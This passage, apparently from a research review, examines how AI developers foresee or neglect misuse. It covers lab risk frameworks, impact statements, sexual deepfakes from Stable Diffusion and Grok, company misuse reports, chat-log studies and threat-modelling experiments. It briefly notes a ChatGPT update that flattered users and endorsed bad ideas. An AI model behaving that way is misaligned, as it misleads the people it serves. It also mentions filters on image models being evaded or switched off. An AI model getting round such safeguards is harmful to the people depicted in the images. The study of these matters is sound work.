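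The case for putting severity first also depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a model creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage, and also helps swindlers take $1,000 each from a million people a year. The expected cost of the attack is $5 billion a year, while the fraud costs $1 billion, so the attack deserves more attention. If the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent, its expected cost falls to $500 million and fraud is the bigger problem.

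The requirement that a harm be "net new" could have excluded most cyberattacks, since AI has mainly made familiar attacks cheaper and faster. OpenAI avoided this by counting a harm as new if AI lets people cause it at a new scale or cost. Some developers in the research on impact statements below instead assume that a familiar misuse can't get worse.

OpenAI has already had to apply the framework to cyberattacks. In August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level, and the company released it two days later with stronger safeguards. The framework delayed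 some of the work by a few weeks at most, but OpenAI had planned for this misuse almost three years earlier rather than assuming idealized users.

### The other lists

Other laboratories have set thresholds for different risks. In May 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI that does AI research, but none for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework already covered cyberattacks, and in September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind set a threshold for everyday fraud or non-consensual intimate imagery. The companies borrow from each other, which may help explain why they leave out similar risks. OpenAI, for example, based its five criteria partly on a framework by Meta.

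OpenAI has since put manipulation back on one of its lists in response to regulation. In May 2026 it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It includes "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

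OpenAI has not yet set levels for manipulation as it has for the other three, and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing a model before release. This is reasonable, because one political post looks much like another until somebody finds the network of accounts behind it. But relying on monitoring also means that the company will usually discover misuse after it has begun. Fraud remains outside the framework unless a single incident is enormous. Forty unrelated frauds the size of the one in Hong Kong would cost $1 billion in total, but they would not count.

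OpenAI does test for more ordinary misuse, and reports the results in a system card, a document about a model's safety that it publishes at release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on difficult conversations modelled on real use, concentrating on cases that OpenAI's earlier models had handled badly. The harmful requests included help with fraud and with planning violent attacks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company therefore now learns from its users in a way it could not when it launched GPT-3.

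These tests measure how a model responds to a harmful request, but not how many people will make one. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use, because it deliberately chose hard cases. If Astra refuses 99 out of 100 fraudulent requests, the number that succeed still depends on whether swindlers make a thousand requests or a hundred million. OpenAI's frameworks do not require a forecast of how many harmful requests people will make, so a reader cannot tell later whether OpenAI underestimated the demand.

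### Why researchers leave misuse out

Academic researchers have had to write about misuse too. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of these statements, chosen at random from 1,899 papers.

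Efficiency was the most common subject, appearing in 90 statements. Bias appeared in 72 and privacy in 58, while only 18 discussed effects on the media, such as fake news and deepfakes. Some authors warned of malicious users, but Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many. Other authors praised their work at length and then added a short caveat. One team ended by noting that its method, like any of its kind, might have military uses.

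The conference's guidance allowed theoretical papers to state that they had no foreseeable consequences for society, and some copied the suggested sentence. Most submissions had a statement of only about 100 words. In a small survey that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statements, and they tended to regard them as a burden. As with the empty templates on Hugging Face, authors may have written little because they wanted to finish the form, not because they thought well of users.

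In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) suspect instead that developers often miss harms because they cannot picture them, a problem that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called a "failure of imagination". In 35 papers accepted for the same conference, they noticed that authors tended to think of harm as war or mass disaster and to overlook harm to individuals. This would help explain why forecasters who worried about drone swarms did not foresee fake nude images.

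Boyarskaya and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture. They chose papers available online before a deadline and did not report how common each pattern was. Readers also cannot tell from a statement whether its author failed to imagine a harm or imagined it and decided not to mention it in a paper that reviewers were about to judge.

Some of their examples count against the idealized-user assumption, because several authors knew that some users might be malicious but treated this as somebody else's problem. One team wrote that whether its work did good or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users". Passing on responsibility in this way resembles the "angel trick" that Parvin and Pollock describe.

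Another argument was that the misuse was already possible. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a team which reasoned that its method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. This may be right for one small improvement, but a series of them can make misuse much easier, even though each team can truthfully say that it introduced nothing radically new.

NeurIPS later replaced the statement with a question on a checklist. Its guidance names disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of harmful use. *IRCAN* (2024), a paper on making language models rely more on the information they are given, answers that its methods have no negative impact when they are used "as intended" and work properly. This is an example of the idealized-user assumption, since intended use excludes misuse by definition.

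*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) contains a more defensible answer, that the work has no direct effects on society. Under the checklist, authors should point out harmful applications if there is a direct path to them, and a study of how the parts of a language model interact may not have one. One example of each answer does not show how often researchers give it.

Interviews are a better way to find out why researchers leave harms out. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists for a 2023 study. Most thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but few did. They had no established method for it, and publishing quickly helped their careers. If this is typical, asking researchers to care more about misuse will achieve little unless they also get time and a method.

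### Developers rank the risks

For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024 and asked each to rank five privacy risks by urgency. One was misuse through harmful applications, such as deepfakes. The others were poor data management, models that leak their training data, unintended uses of what people type into models, and attacks that extract private information from models.

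Of the 25 developers, seven ranked misuse first and five ranked it last. Its average rank was 2.72, the best of the five risks, but random answers would be expected to average 3. The developers produced 23 different orderings, about as many as 25 people would produce by choosing at random from the 120 possible orderings. The exercise therefore shows almost no agreement about whether misuse matters more than the other risks.

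One developer ranked attacks on models last, partly because they required skill, and also argued that because most people have good intentions, developers should concentrate on the accidental risks that affect this majority. This is the idealized-user assumption as a deliberate policy. Most people do have good intentions, but the conclusion does not follow, because a few misusers can harm many well-meaning people. Some other developers thought accidental harm was worse than deliberate harm, while four pointed out that better AI would make malicious users more capable.

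Klymenko and colleagues found most of the developers through LinkedIn and the rest through personal contacts, and sent them the questions in advance. Google partly funded the study, and three of the authors worked there. The developers ranked a list that already included misuse, so the ranking does not measure how many would have thought of it themselves. Many of those who worried about misuse talked about propaganda and other harms to society that have little to do with privacy, and these concerns may have raised its rank.

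A few developers explained a high ranking by recalling a recent incident. Others could easily picture misuse because they remembered actual cases, such as a fake video of a politician or a caller imitating a relative. Remembering real cases gives developers some protection against failing to imagine misuse, but it makes their judgement depend on which misuses reach the news.

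## What deployed AI systems are misused for

Only records of use show what people actually did with AI systems, since developers' documents describe what the developers thought might go wrong. Sexual images of real people are the best-documented misuse of AI, because many are public and researchers can count them. Fraud and propaganda are harder to count, since the people responsible try to make their work look ordinary.

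### The 2019 census

In 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold software for detecting deepfakes, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as it had found seven months earlier. Of these, 96 per cent were pornographic, and all the pornographic ones showed women. Four websites devoted to deepfake pornography had about 134 million views. Public concern was mostly about politics. The US House intelligence committee held a hearing on deepfakes that June, which dealt mainly with elections and national security.

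Deeptrace could easily search a website devoted to fake pornography but had no way to find a fake video that a swindler had sent to one victim, so it would have undercounted fraud. But it found fewer than 600 non-pornographic videos, and it would have had to miss about 13,500 more for pornography to make up only half the total. A count of videos also can't measure harm, since one fake of a president might do more damage than a thousand fakes that hardly anyone watches. Most of the women in the census were actresses and singers, so it largely missed the pictures that people made of classmates and colleagues and shared privately.

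The hobbyists who popularised face-swapping software in 2017 used it to make pornography themselves, so this was not a misuse they failed to foresee. The academics who invented the underlying methods probably did not foresee it. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an early technique for making realistic images, does not discuss misuse, though its sample faces were so small and blurred that a warning would have seemed odd. Nobody who built an image generator after 2019 could reasonably claim that this misuse was unforeseen.

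### A filter and its removal

OpenAI planned for sexual misuse of DALL-E 2, a program that turns written descriptions into realistic pictures. When the company released it in April 2022, it kept the model on its own computers. It also reported removing sexual images from the training data and blocking explicit requests and celebrities' names. Researchers later got some sexual content past the filters, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people.

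Four months later Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion with open weights, so anyone could download the model, run it privately and modify it. The company had trained it on pictures from the web that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. It added a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people mostly chose celebrities. That September, a new technique let them train the model to depict anyone from three to five photographs.

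Stability AI included a filter, which shows that it had thought of sexual images. Its chief executive told The Verge that users were responsible for whether they behaved ethically and legally. This sounds more like accepting misuse on principle than underestimating it, although he gave no figure for the misuse he expected.

What Stability AI did next is better evidence. In November 2022 it released a second version, trained on data from which it had filtered adult content, and users complained. The next major version, SDXL, appeared in July 2023, and Stability AI seems to have dropped the filtering. Kamachee and colleagues infer this from how people used the model, because the technical report does not describe the training data. On Civitai, the main website for sharing modified models, they counted the versions that users had tagged as sexual:

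| Model | Filtered training data? | Sexual versions on Civitai | Ratio of sexual to other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The first model had 200 times as many sexual versions as the second, but this exaggerates the filter's direct effect because few people modified the second model for any purpose. The ratio of sexual versions to other versions was only about two and a half times as high for the first model. But the filter may also explain some of the second model's general unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not produce sexual content.

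Most of these users presumably wanted legal pornography of imaginary people. If Stability AI did remove the filter to win them back, that would be accepted misuse, because the removal also made it easier to generate pornography of real women, and by 2023 the company had good reason to know this.

### Ten video models

By 2025, video generators had improved about as much as image generators had in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues examined all ten families of general-purpose open-weight video models that had been released since 2024 and had more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. They looked for anything the developers had reported about preventing non-consensual intimate imagery.

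The developers had reported very little. Five licences prohibited the imagery. Only the published report on Cosmos described tests for sexual content, and the report on Alibaba's model, Wan, had one sentence about filtering such content from the training data. Four developers had published nothing on the subject. None of the ten described releasing a model in stages or making it harder to retrain for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all of them and got one short reply, from the developers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing but gave no details.

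A ban in the licence shows that a developer foresaw the misuse but does little to prevent it, because nobody can enforce a licence on a stranger's computer. Those five developers therefore either accepted the misuse or badly overestimated how far people would obey the ban. The other developers' silence is harder to interpret, especially since Kamachee and colleagues searched only English documents. A company building a realistic video generator in 2025 had very likely thought of fake pornography.

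Wan accounted for 94 per cent of the sexual videos that the researchers found on Civitai and 91 per cent of the other videos, so its high share of sexual videos mainly reflects its popularity on the site. The difference was larger on Reddit, where Wan had 40 per cent of the search results in sexual forums and 16 per cent in ordinary ones. Both sets of figures cover all sexual content, because the researchers could not tell from a search whether the person in a video was real or had consented.

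For comparison, Kamachee and colleagues checked Grok Imagine, a generator that Elon Musk's company xAI had deliberately allowed to make sexual videos. In November 2025 its share of sexual content on Reddit was 0.58 times its share of ordinary content, against 1.39 for Wan. Someone using those figures to predict the next scandal would have wrongly picked Wan over Grok Imagine.

### Eleven days of Grok

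Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X (formerly Twitter), where it publicly answers users' public requests. In late December 2025, X let all its users ask Grok to alter photographs. On 31 December, Musk, who controls both X and xAI, posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. It posted the results publicly, often where the women would see them.

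The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, each estimated how many of the images were sexualized:

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What it counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of women, men and children |
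| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3 million, including 23,338 of children |

The Center's total includes almost two million images of women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. That is close to the other estimate's minimum of 1.8 million, so most of the gap between the two comes from images that did not show women. Some of those may have been jokes about men in bikinis, since Musk had started the trend with such a joke.

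In a random sample of 20,000, sampling error would typically change the Center's total by no more than about 1 per cent either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone could put the true figure for children anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

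The larger uncertainty is what the images were. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The Center classified the images with an AI tool and did not examine the requests behind them, so it could not tell whether Grok had altered a real photograph or invented a person, whether the person had agreed, or whether the original was already revealing. The total would include, for example, an image made for a woman who asked Grok to change the colour of her own bikini.

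Counts of sexualized images depend heavily on the definition used. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 an hour, but the Center's total implies an average of more than 11,000 an hour over eleven days. A peak cannot be lower than the average, so the two counts must have used different definitions or covered different images. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images the group found showed people in "minimal attire", a share between the other two.

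Three million is therefore probably too high a count of non-consensual images on X, but both estimates leave out images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. Even if only one in ten of the Center's images showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would be about 300,000 in eleven days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. This comparison shows how fast the images spread but doesn't measure their harm, because the forum's videos were usually far more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini.

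People who want sexual fakes can ask others to make them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes a board for such requests on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Its dataset covers 41 days and includes 3,661 threads with 80,366 posts containing images or videos, about 2,000 a day. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day.

Most of the people using Grok had probably never visited a board like that. They could make a request in one sentence, in an app they already had, and see thousands of other people doing the same. Chris Wetherell had similarly feared that the retweet would draw people into abuse they would never have started themselves. The demand for sexual fakes was much larger than a count of specialist forums would have suggested, because part of it appeared only when X made them easy to get.

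### What xAI had been told

There had been warnings that Grok could undress people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media, published seven months before the flood, that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. Safety staff at X also repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people quoted in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*.

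The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. Both lawsuits draw heavily on news reports, so they do not independently confirm what the Post's sources said.

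Virginia also quotes Grok's published instructions, in which xAI told it to "assume good intent". The phrase plainly expresses the idealized-user assumption, but it shows only how xAI wanted Grok to behave, not that xAI believed its users all meant well. A company whose chatbot refuses too many harmless requests might write the same instruction while knowing that some of its users mean harm.

The company, which has since renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence, said instead that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms, according to Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026).

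The company's response at the time does not support its account very well. On 8 January, more than a week after the surge began, X limited image generation to paying users, which in Virginia's view "simply made that generation profitable". About a week later, it said nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothes, but Grok's own app and website still allowed it. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website.

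On this evidence, X and xAI accepted this kind of misuse. They may also have underestimated how much of it there would be, since they are unlikely to have planned for investigations on several continents. However, nobody has published an internal estimate from before the launch.

X's reports to European regulators are weak evidence that the company underestimated misuse. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If X believed that rating, it had badly misjudged the danger, but a company has an obvious reason to tell its regulator that a risk is low.

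### Eleven months later

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Regulators with power to fine X have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding.

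The European Commission had not decided its own case by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law and would rather see the Commission enforce the existing one. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that French judges have been investigating X since May over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data.

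The American lawsuits rely on consumer protection law. Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be decided at trial. If a court counted each of 23,000 images as a violation, the penalty would be about $58 million, but Virginia can presumably claim only for violations involving its own consumers.

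Before its shares went on sale, SpaceX told investors that Grok's legal risks could cost more than €460 million, Clubic reports. The filing shows that a company can estimate the cost of misuse when securities law gives it a reason to, but it came after the scandal, so it does not show what xAI expected beforehand.

### What the companies catch

Misuse of chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) is less visible, because most of it happens in private conversations. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which someone copies a model by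 training another on its answers.

The users Anthropic caught included suspected government spies, criminals, makers of commercial spyware and state propaganda institutions. Some built fake dating apps to cheat people, and others built systems to identify dissidents. In most of the cyberattacks, AI agents did or coordinated much of the work, while people chose the targets and looked through what the agents had stolen. Anthropic thinks individuals can now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, much as the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI predicted.

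The cases do not show how common any of this misuse is. Anthropic writes that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. If ten thousand people had asked Claude, its AI model, to improve a scam letter, they might not appear at all, whereas one spy with an original method would get several pages. The seven areas are therefore not a ranking by frequency.

Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is less selective than a handful of case studies, but it still includes only people the company caught. Better detection would increase the number of bans even if misuse stayed the same.

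Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) explains that people who misuse its models usually combine them with websites and social media accounts. One Chinese influence operator used several companies' models. Two companies might therefore report the same operation, and neither would see someone running an open-weight model at home.

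What a company reports also depends on its product and its interests. Sexual imagery is probably the most common misuse of image generators, but it is not one of Anthropic's seven areas because people mainly use Claude for writing and programming. The list does include distillation, which threatens Anthropic's business more directly than it threatens the public. The company also benefits from appearing vigilant. None of this makes the cases false, and outsiders would know much less without them.

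### News reports and chat logs

Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google (2024) collected about 200 news reports of people misusing generative AI between January 2023 and March 2024. Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at 27 per cent, followed by making money from things like mass-produced articles, at 21 per cent, and scams, at 18 per cent. Most of the misuse required little technical skill.

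Marchal's team ranked politics as the most common area of misuse, whereas Deeptrace had found almost nothing but pornography. The results differ partly because Marchal's team covered text and sound as well as video. But the team also relied on news reports, and journalists have more reason to report a fake recording of a candidate than another fake picture of an actress. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports too and has the same bias. Neither source can show how rare misuse is, because ordinary uses, such as writing a cover letter with a chatbot, go unreported.

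Chat logs include people who misuse chatbots. Researchers collected a million conversations for WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. Automatic filters flagged more than 10 per cent of the users' messages as toxic. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where people compare chatbots, about 5 per cent of conversations were flagged.

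Both figures probably overstate misuse. These services did not require an account, which attracted people who were afraid of losing an account elsewhere, and a few heavy users can contribute a large share of the messages. Toxicity is also a poor measure of harm. Much of the flagged material in WildChat is sexual fiction, which may break a company's rules without hurting anybody, while the filters would miss a polite, well-written letter asking a pensioner for her bank details. People who know that researchers will publish their conversations are also unlikely to plan a serious crime in them.

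*How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published with academic economists in September 2025, had much better data. Software classified about 1.1 million conversations without any researcher reading them. Almost 80 per cent of use was for practical guidance, finding information or writing. This is the best evidence that most people use chatbots for ordinary things, so a designer who pictures a well-meaning user is right nearly all the time.

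The study is much weaker evidence about misuse, which it was not designed to find. It left out accounts that OpenAI had banned, and it sorted messages by topic instead of by purpose. A student's request for help with an email and a scammer's would both count as "writing".

The sample of 1.1 million conversations would have been large enough for a rough estimate of how common fraud is. If one conversation in 10,000 involved fraud, the sample would contain about 110 of them, enough to give the true rate to within about 20 per cent. But fraudulent conversations are hard to recognise. Suppose a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. It would flag about 1,210 conversations, of which only 110 would be fraudulent, and anyone who trusted it would overestimate fraud by a factor of eleven.

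### Advice nobody had planned for

The logs are more useful for finding uses that surprised developers without breaking any rules. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company explained the mistake in May and admitted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Such advice had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

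OpenAI had spent years preparing for propagandists and hackers, and it was less prepared for users who were lonely or unwell. This was not a failure to anticipate misuse, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband isn't misusing it. It is closer to what happened on Usenet, whose designers prepared for forged articles but did not expect people to want so much conversation with strangers.

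OpenAI foresaw that people might come to rely on ChatGPT emotionally, but it underestimated this use. In August 2024 it warned of this risk in its system card for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after some testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. As early as the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed to see people confide in ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a therapist.

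Only a small share of conversations with chatbots are about emotional support or companionship. *How People Use ChatGPT* put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 per cent of messages. Anthropic examined about 4.5 million conversations with Claude in 2025 and classed 2.9 per cent as seeking advice, emotional support or companionship. A list of popular uses of AI in Harvard Business Review the same year ranked therapy and companionship first, but it drew largely on online forums, where people are more likely to describe getting help with their marriage than with a spreadsheet.

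In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and the figure does not show whether ChatGPT's answers helped or harmed them. None of them would have appeared in OpenAI's threat reports, because its investigators were looking for people who meant to harm others.

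## Experiments on methods for anticipating misuse

Software engineers have had formal methods for imagining hostile users, known as threat modelling, since the late 1990s. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) describes threat modelling as four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on how well these methods help people work out what can go wrong, but they have rarely followed a product after its launch to see what did go wrong.

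### Misuse cases and attack trees

A use case describes, step by step, how someone does something with a system. For example, a subscriber to an online newspaper logs in, opens today's edition and reads it. The Norwegian researchers Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed writing misuse cases in the same form. For each use case, a team asks how a hostile person could do harm through it and writes down that person's steps. The team then marks "capture points", where the system could prevent or detect the misuse. If the misuser gets in by guessing the subscriber's password, one capture point might be a limit on failed logins. The team has no list of threats to work from, so it relies on its own imagination.

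Bruce Schneier's attack trees, from 1999, begin with the attacker's goal. The analyst writes the goal at the top, the ways of achieving it underneath, and the ways of achieving each of those below that, until the steps are concrete. If the goal is to read someone's private messages, the attacker could guess the password, or could steal the phone and unlock it. To protect the messages, the designer has to block every alternative joined by "or", but only one of the steps joined by "and".

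Analysts can draw attack trees only for the attacker goals they think of. In *Threat Modeling*, a survey of twelve methods, Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) consider attack trees useful only to people who already understand the system and its security problems well.

Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in 2009 with 63 students, who tended to find more threats with attack trees but did not prefer them. This result is more credible because the researchers had invented misuse cases themselves. However, as Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen point out in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Opdahl and Sindre did not judge whether the threats were correct or relevant, so a student who listed ten far-fetched attacks would have scored higher than one who listed five likely ones. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense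 tree acceptability* (2025) cites another comparison, by Karpati and colleagues, that also favoured attack trees.

Other experiments have mostly found that the choice of diagram makes little difference. In one, 75 students did about equally well with misuse cases and with a notation designed for confidence tricks inside a business. In another, 33 students found no more threats when they drew misuse cases onto a map of the system's parts, but they thought of significantly more ways to stop the threats.

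### Microsoft's checklist

STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers invented in 1999, requires less imagination. The name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (doing something one has no permission to do). The analyst follows four steps:

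1. Draw a diagram of how data moves between users, programs and databases, and list any security assumptions.
2. Look up which of the six kinds of threat can affect each part of the diagram.
3. For each match, go through a published catalogue of specific threats and keep those that apply.
4. Write up the results, for example as misuse cases.

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on 57 master's students in computer science over three years. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. Each team spent about 25 hours on the task, half of that time on writing it up.

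The average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Excluding write-up time, it found 1.8 correct threats an hour. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with some security built in and found 0.5 an hour. Overall, the teams missed between 64 and 69 per cent of the threats.

Teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students considered the method fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a team that has completed the checklist may be more confident than it should be.

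Two of the researchers decided which threats in Microsoft's catalogue applied to the newspaper system, and counted a threat as missed if a team had not given an example of it. The students had the same catalogue, so the test measured how thoroughly they worked through it, and a threat outside the catalogue could not count as missed. Nobody compared the reports with attacks on a real newspaper.

The participants were students, but this may matter less than it seems. In a different security exercise, Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues found that students identified most of the threats that experts did, and some that the experts did not. The students concentrated on preventing attacks, while experienced professionals also planned what to do after one.

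The third year of the STRIDE study also produced some direct evidence about the idealized-user assumption. Before using STRIDE, the four teams had to write security requirements for the newspaper system. Scandariato and colleagues describe the teams' attitude to the system's functions as "very idealistic". The teams assumed that users would somehow prove who they were, and did not consider that anyone might exploit a function to get round the rules. After the STRIDE analysis, they wanted hard-to-guess passwords, monitoring for suspicious logins, protection against dishonest insiders and a way for customers to tell the real site from a scam.

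A checklist may therefore correct some of the assumption's effects, though it took about 18 hours' work per student. The evidence comes from only four teams, with no control group. The students were also looking at the same system for a second time, so they might have improved without any method.

STRIDE is less suited to misuse by authorized users. All six of its threat types involve breaking a security rule, but a harasser who adds a woman to an insulting Twitter list is logged in as himself and using the feature as permitted. Facebook's security staff similarly watched for Russ​ians breaking into accounts in 2016 and were slow to notice that they were also opening accounts of their own.

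### Cards and villains

Two other methods start from the attacker's character. Researchers at the University of Washington designed the Security Cards, a deck of 42 cards: 9 on how an attack could affect people, 13 on attackers' motives, 11 on their resources and 9 on their methods. Participants read some of the cards, sort those in each group by how relevant and risky they are for their system, and combine them into possible attacks. The motives include "malice or revenge", "desire or obsession" and "curiosity or boredom" as well as money and politics. The effects include damage to relationships and emotional well-being. Forecasters who worried about drone swarms tended to overlook these motives and harms.

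A persona non grata is a made-up hostile user. Designers commonly invent personas to represent the customers they want. Researchers at DePaul University adapted the idea by asking teams to describe an unwanted user's motives, goals and skills, and then the misuse cases that user might carry out.

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) gives the example of Mike, a former contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment and wants revenge on the local authority for turning him down for a job. He knows the equipment and can steal a control computer, so he disables the alarms at pumping stations and releases sewage into parks and rivers. Mead based Mike on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted of doing this in 2000. The example shows clearly how to write a hostile persona, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have thought of Mike before Boden's attack.

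The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University compared STRIDE, the Security Cards and hostile personas in 2015 and 2016. More than 250 people took part, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance program or a set of drones, then did the same with another method and the other system. Mead reports results for 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using the cards and 17 using personas. Professionals drew up a list of threat types, and the researchers' main measure was how many of these each team found.

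No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. STRIDE teams reported few false threats, but their results varied greatly and seemed to depend on who was on the team, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*. Collectively, the teams using the cards found almost every kind of threat, but they also reported many false ones. Teams using personas were the most consistent, but they tended to find the same limited set of threats.

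The cards' wide coverage may be partly due to the number of teams that used them. Suppose any one team has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular obscure threat. The chance that at least one of n teams notices it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Even if the methods are equally good, that chance is 69 per cent for 23 teams and 49 per cent for 13. A company usually has only one team, so what a typical team finds matters more to it than what 23 teams find between them.

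It is also unclear how many of the "false" threats were really false. Mead acknowledges that items outside the professionals' list "may be false positives or just unusual". This is a serious problem for anyone interested in foresight, because if a team in 2015 had predicted something that no professional had thought of and that happened in 2018, there would have been no way to count the prediction as correct in the study.

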